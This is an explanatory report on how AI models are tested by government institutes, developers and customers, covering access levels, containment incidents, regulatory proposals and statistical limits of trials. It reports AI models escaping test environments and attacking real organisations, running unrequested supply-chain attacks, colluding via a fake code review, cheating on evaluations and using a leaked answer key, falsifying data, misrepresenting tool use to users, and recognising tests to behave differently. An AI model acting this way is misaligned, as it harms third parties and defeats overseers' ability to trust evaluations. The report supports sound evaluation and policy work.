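None of these agreements lets a government stop a release. In June, Trump signed an executive order that provided for voluntary government access to models but did not require developers to seek approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework for testing hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August, is also voluntary. When the government wanted to shut down Claude Fable 5, it had to use export controls.

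### A small centre with a large job

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits to the companies and organisations that tried Mythos Preview. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff, technical expertise and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements might help by bringing in more resources.

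The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) notes that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that officials could now change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

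The centre's duty to test AI models is already in tension with its other official duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main contact in the government and lists opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology among its tasks. Its test results may still be right, but outsiders would find them easier to trust if the centre published them.

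### What the government institutes test

AISI has a set of 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also describes a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and only one other model had ever done so.

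A single company would struggle to make this comparison, because developers don't normally have full access to each other's unreleased or restricted models. The result also matters for judging Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because within weeks a rival had publicly released a model with roughly the same measured skill, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse.

In the United States, CAISI helped Scale AI develop DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private. It presents DualChem partly as a way to study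 uplift, but the test has the same limitation as Amazon's benchmarks for Nova.

AISI also studies problems that some companies' policies leave out. For example, it has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which none of Amazon's thresholds covers. Another AISI team attacks the systems that developers use to monitor their own models at work. A customer could not run that test because those systems are internal to the developer.

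### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

An outside tester can get anything from an ordinary account to a desk in the developer's office.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to the finished product | Whether the whole product resists the attacks tried | What the model could do if an attack succeeded |
| The model with its classifiers off | What the model does when only its training restrains it | How well the public version is protected |
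| A version that rarely or never refuses | Something close to the limit of the model's abilities | Whether users could reach those abilities |
| Records of the model's reasoning and of the company's tests | Whether a failure came from inability, caution or a broken test | What happened in tests the company didn't share |
| Staff, internal systems and documents | Whether the company follows its own rules, and how it uses the model internally | Anything that staff conceal or don't know |

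More access doesn't replace the simpler tests, because a tester still has to measure a model's abilities and its safeguards separately.

The tester also needs enough computing power. AISI found that giving an AI agent more computing power changed its measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A poorly funded institute could run a sound test and still underestimate what a well-funded attacker would get from the same model. CAISI's budget is therefore a problem for the accuracy of its results as well as for the number of models it can test.

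Records matter partly because models cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a tester who sees only the final score may credit a model with a skill it didn't use. Models can also work out that they are being tested. In one experiment, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this might behave better during a test than elsewhere.

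Testers rarely publish how long they had to test a model. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently been given only days for newer models. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements sets no minimum testing period. AISI had only a brief first round with Fable 5's safeguards, whereas companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview for months. Customers can therefore have much longer with a model than the government testers who look for its worst uses.

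### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why removing a safeguard can be useful. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The simulated people and projects that the model could attack were outside its task, and nobody had asked it to attack them.

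Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its system card, which describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers intend, and as better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran simulations based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or roughly one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

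Both results can be right. OpenAI measured how often Astra misbehaved during ordinary work, where it presumably had little reason to attack anyone. AISI measured its behavior in a hacking exercise where an attack was possible and no classifier would stop it. An employer who wants help with routine programming may care more about OpenAI's figure, but a security company planning to let Astra run unsupervised should give more weight to AISI's.

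Customers normally use the public version with classifiers on, so the 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often it will attack somebody. The figure also counts completed attacks, so some of the difference may come from Astra, the more capable model, succeeding where Sol would have tried and failed. OpenAI acknowledges that its own evidence is also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

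OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on 28 September. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but for more than three weeks, customers deciding whether to use the model could not see them.

### Tests that reached real systems

A model without classifiers needs a more secure test environment, and in 2026 several testers failed to provide one. Over the summer it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from test environments and some had broken into real systems while pursuing their assigned goals, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Google's case involved Gemini in a May 2026 test by the contractor Irregular, and Meta's also occurred in a test with Irregular. When several developers rely on the same contractor, a mistake in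 its set-up can affect all of them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The article also reports that harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

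The tests in the first three cases were misconfigured. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that this explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later retreated from the letter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A faulty set-up explains how a model could reach a real organisation but not why it attacked one. The model may have assumed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. That would be less worrying than a deliberate decision to harm strangers, but the damage to the organisations would be the same.

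AISI had its own incident while running one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking classifiers disabled. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into somebody else's software project and had a second agent pretend to have reviewed it. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

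AISI had deliberately connected these agents to the internet, so they didn't escape. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions and considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. He is right about the set-up, but the result is still evidence about the models' training, which was supposed to keep them to the assigned task without a classifier and apparently did in most runs.

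AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people affected. It is also restricting internet access in its hacking tests and adding monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is reviewing its test designs so that containment no longer depends on a model behaving well. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside hacking evaluations for several weeks.

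In October CAISI and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for anyone who trains or tests highly capable agents. The practices call for testers to block all network connections not on an approved list, plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, and decide in advance when to shut it down. After an incident, testers should check that the controls work before restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want companies to report near-misses as well as incidents. Near-misses show which controls are weak before anyone outside the test gets hurt.

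Stricter containment can make a test less realistic, because an agent confined to an artificial network may lack information or tools that a real attacker would have. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. A detailed simulation, like the one AISI used for Astra, is safer, but it takes more work to build and the model may detect that it is artificial.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

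Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for compulsory tests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release. He proposed that qualified outsiders test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also proposed that a government agency be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. On 12 June, the government had Fable 5 withdrawn without any such process.

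Anthropic's accompanying proposal would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would almost certainly meet the financial condition. Each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator, publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

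In September, Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary accord that asks companies to commission outside assessments and have independent board committees review the results. The signatories included the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch that day, but Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) does not list either as a signatory.

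Amodei went further on 30 November with five rules that he wants Congress to pass. Anthropic already follows weaker versions of some of them.

| Proposed rule | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release | Started such assessments |
| Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Agreed to voluntary tests by CAISI |
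| Place outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's | Brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop later ones | Adopted a trial wait of 14 days |
| Block training or use when a model's abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

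The first and fourth rules cover internal use, which tests before release can miss. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and in that time the model could cause harm or help build a more dangerous successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei still opposes a complete pause in development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

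Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. That is a rare public example of a test delaying a product. But Anthropic did the testing and made the decision itself, and it could reverse the decision without anyone else's approval.

### Who pays the evaluators, and whom they tell

An evaluator inside a company could see internal test results, question staff and watch how employees use an unreleased model. OpenAI has also promised to bring in outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* points out that neither company's promise settles who should pay the evaluators, what they may see or whom they should report to. Many evaluators are small non-profits. If a developer pays an evaluator and can end its contract, the evaluator has a reason to avoid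 offending the developer.

Staff may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages, but the dispute shows why evaluators need written rules about what employees may disclose, since access to staff is of little use if they are afraid to answer.

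A law could help by letting a government agency choose the evaluators or charge all developers a fee to fund them. It could also require evaluators to report serious findings to the agency as well as to the company.

### The objections

In August, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, attacked an earlier plan for a testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted that models would wait in line while China caught up. With CAISI at its present size, a queue seems likely. Amodei's plan could shorten it by licensing private testers, and Congress could set deadlines and provide more money. But delays also happen under voluntary testing. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks after officials acted without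 a settled procedure.

The proposed waiting period could also reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by its full length, it could use up between a sixth and half of the lead over China. The actual delay would probably be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports to China to help preserve the lead.

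Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei offers no protection against a bad regulator. He also argues that the largest developers could shape the rules to keep out competitors, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Limiting the rules to the biggest companies, as Anthropic proposed in June, spares start-ups the compliance costs until they grow. But the big companies could still influence the tests, and a regulator that depends on them for access and expertise might be slow to oppose them. Publishing the test methods and giving developers a right of appeal would reduce both risks.

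Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In his view, testing such a model before release is too late, because the danger begins once the company has built it. Amodei's rules on internal training partly address this concern, but they rely on tests to detect the danger in time, which is uncertain because of cheating and models that recognise tests.

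Critics also distrust Anthropic's proposals because of a draft bill that leaked earlier in the autumn. According to a critic whom thezvi quotes, the bill would have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. In November Amodei asked instead for federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further, as the Greek publication InfoCom reports. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules and passed the tests.

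Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want an AI law, but that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could still resist such a law.

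## What can a potential customer's test not show?

Government testers examine only some models and may publish their findings weeks after a release, so a company deciding whether to buy a model relies mostly on the developer's results and its own trial. From a good trial, the company can learn whether the model does the company's work well enough to be worth the price, but it can learn much less about how safe the model is.

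### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a bank gives a new model 300 customer requests and the model handles all of them properly. The bank still can't conclude that the model never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

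A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable in a tool that drafts emails, but not in one that moves money. Even much lower rates produce many failures in a large service.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 300 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance | Failures a day at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 | 10,000 |
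| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.15% | About 600,000 | 50 |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would probably not appear in the bank's trial, but it would occur about 1,000 times a day in the large service. These figures also assume that the 300 requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. If they were 300 versions of the same request, the trial would be much weaker evidence that failures are rare.

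Serious failures can be too rare for a customer's test to find reliably. The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) work out to about one flag for serious misbehaviour per 1,600 simulated coding tasks for Astra and one per 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer that tried 300 such tasks on each model would have a 55% chance of seeing no serious misbehaviour from either, and so no sign that Sol misbehaved about twice as often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test of 300 runs would have a 60% chance of finding no falsified data.

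Testers can learn more from the same questions by asking each one many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each question produced a harmful answer, then used the ten most dangerous questions to predict how dangerous the worst question in a much larger set would be. When it used 900 questions to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger early, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that later users will ask the same kinds of questions.

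OpenAI has tried replaying old conversations and having the new model write the next answer. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's study of about 1.3 million conversations. Even at that scale, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Red teamers can look for rarer failures by trying to provoke them.

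A customer can also limit the damage from failures it didn't find. If the large service sent 1% of its requests to the new model at first, a one-in-10,000 failure would occur about ten times a day instead of 1,000, but this helps only if somebody notices those failures.

### Tasks from only one business

A customer tests the tasks it cares about, so its results may not apply to anyone else's. Even a small difference in instructions can change them completely. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, according to the system card. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500, about a thirtieth of the earlier rate. (The 29.2% that AISI later published for completed attacks presumably comes from a different set of runs.)

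A company whose staff always state a task's limits could therefore conclude that Astra almost never strays, while one whose staff don't might see very different behaviour. OpenAI itself tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases and Sol in 48%. That is a real improvement, but AISI's results show that it didn't carry over to a different set of tasks.

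Other people's tasks are still useful for testing. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average when based on its own recent conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A company with few records could add public conversations to its test, or pool results with firms in other industries. It should also include requests from departments that might adopt the model later, since people tend to find new uses for a tool once they have it.

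### How hard the tester tried

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may come from a lack of ability or from a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or too few attempts. Customers usually stop testing once a model works well enough for them and have little reason to look for the limit of what it can do. Their tests are therefore especially weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

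Jones and colleagues found that a harmful request the model almost always refuses can still produce useful instructions if somebody repeats it often enough. A customer that tries each request once would record only the refusal.

A test designed around one model can also underrate another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. Choosing the questions separately for each model gave better results.

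Limited access and time also restrict what a test can show. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's full ability, and that limits on the number of requests can stop testers from collecting enough results. Even specialists often have only days to test a model. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra.

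More time would help, as would the deeper access that some government testers get, but few customers have either. Any customer can still record how many attempts it made and with which tools, and report that the model "did not do this in 20 attempts" instead of claiming that the model can't do it.

### When the released product is different

The developer may change the model between a customer's trial and the release, as Anthropic could with the version of Claude Opus 4.6 it gave to early customers. It may also change the safeguards. A company that tried Claude Fable 5 for debugging in early June 2026 would have found it more useful than it was in July, when a new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often.

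The software around the model is easier to overlook. OpenAI's researchers replayed conversations to forecast several kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the model before GPT-5.5. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The actual rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers updated their method after the release but fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

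To find out why, OpenAI's researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's users with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations matched, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the test set-up. They concluded that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test had copied the real set-up perfectly. OpenAI runs both the model and the product, yet differences between its test and the product still made the error larger. A customer that tests a model before connecting it to its own databases and tools probably faces a bigger difference between the test and actual use.

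OpenAI reduced the problem for coding agents by having a second model imitate the tools the agent would use. It gave this second model the original code, past tool results and read-only access to some other systems. Another model compared simulated runs with real ones and tried to pick out the real run. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time before these additions and 49.5% afterwards. Random guessing would give 50%.

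Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. A customer can follow the same rule by saving its test tasks and running them again whenever the model, the safeguards or its own software changes.

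### Models that recognise a test

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

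Models also notice tests without being prompted to. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real conversations. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on test recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

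It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but results on other tests changed little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which this had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. A customer shouldn't assume that every well-behaved model behaves well only because it recognises the test, but good behaviour alone can't rule this out. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly for this reason and partly because the testing period was short.

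A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly concluded that they weren't real, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI is running further experiments to find out.

Running the same test more often doesn't show how a model behaves in real use, because every extra run measures behaviour in a test. Mixing tests with real use doesn't show it either if the tester looks only at the average score. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well in tests and never in real use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Their average scores over an equal mix are identical, so the tester has to measure behaviour in tests and in real use separately and compare the results.

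Customers have an advantage here because their real work looks less like a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the traditional tests OpenAI tried. Agents may still recognize replayed work as a test, though. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI therefore also compared Astra with Sol using only the tasks where neither showed these signs, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Customers could do the same check if the developer let them read the model's reasoning.

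### Questions the model has seen before

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because models had memorised answers. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test.

While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the style of the questions that it was being tested, identified the test, and found and used the answer key. Anthropic later improved its method for detecting such cases and found 11 more in one version of the test. It reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This correction covered only the cases that the original check had missed, so it doesn't show how much leaked answers could have raised the score without any checks.

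A company's private records protect well against both problems. They are less useful if the work is on a public website, or if the company already sent it to the developer under terms that allow training. The safest tasks date from after the model's training ended. Similar tasks in the training data can inflate a score even if the exact questions are new. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of safeguard tests from an automated attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data.

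### Who gains from the result

A company that has promised its users an AI feature wants the model early and may also want early access to the next one. A hosting platform earns fees if the model sells, an investor gains if the developer succeeds, and a competitor gains if the model fails. Amazon had all of these interests in Claude Fable 5.

Such interests don't make a finding false. If a second team can reproduce a safeguard bypass, the bypass is real whoever found it first. Bias is more likely to affect what the tester looks for, how it describes the results and whether it reports them. For example, if test results show that a model is slightly unreliable, a platform might call it "promising" while a competitor might call it "unfit for business".

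Confidentiality terms make these biases harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outside assessors private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Some secrecy is reasonable, and Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ways to protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers. But such an agreement might also stop a customer from warning others about an ordinary defect.

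Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of 20 customers independently has a 50% chance of finding it. If all 20 would publish what they found, the chance that nobody would report the fault would be about one in a million, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that the model had no such fault. If contracts allowed only two of them to publish, that chance would be 25%. Outsiders usually don't know how many testers are free to publish, so they can't tell how strong the evidence is.

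Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer can't simply choose a lenient auditor. Customers quoted on a launch page could likewise state whether they invest in the developer, sell its model or needed its approval to publish.

Testers can also commit to a method before they see the results, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-5.4. One of their predictions was that replaying conversations would forecast misbehaviour better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues report that the results did not support this overall, although replaying did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. OpenAI's shorter announcement includes the better performance on those behaviours but not the overall result. Without the advance prediction, the full paper might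 have left out the overall result too.

### What customers can test better than anyone else

OpenAI's study also provides some of the best evidence for testing on ordinary work. In 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed substantially from one model to the next, replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right seven times, little better than chance. But difficult prompts are still necessary for finding rare and severe failures.

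Customers have plenty of ordinary requests, including many that the developer can't use. OpenAI excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files from its ChatGPT study, so its forecasts are least informative about the uses that many companies pay for. A bank or hospital could rerun its own past requests on a new model. It would need permission to use the records and a reliable way to grade the answers, but not access to the model's internals.

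A customer's staff can also recognise mistakes that a general evaluator would miss. An experienced claims handler knows which plausible answer would break the insurer's rules, and an engineer knows which harmless-looking change would stop an old payment system from working. Amazon's researchers apparently needed only days to find a bypass in Fable 5 that other testers had missed in thousands of hours. One success doesn't show that customers are generally better testers, but it is a good reason to have people with different experience test a model.

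Customers lose money when a model they rely on fails, so they have a strong reason to look for faults before they buy. This partly offsets their wish to have the product early, but only for failures that would hurt their own business. A bank, for example, has good reason to check whether a model sends payments to the wrong account, but much less reason to check whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent.
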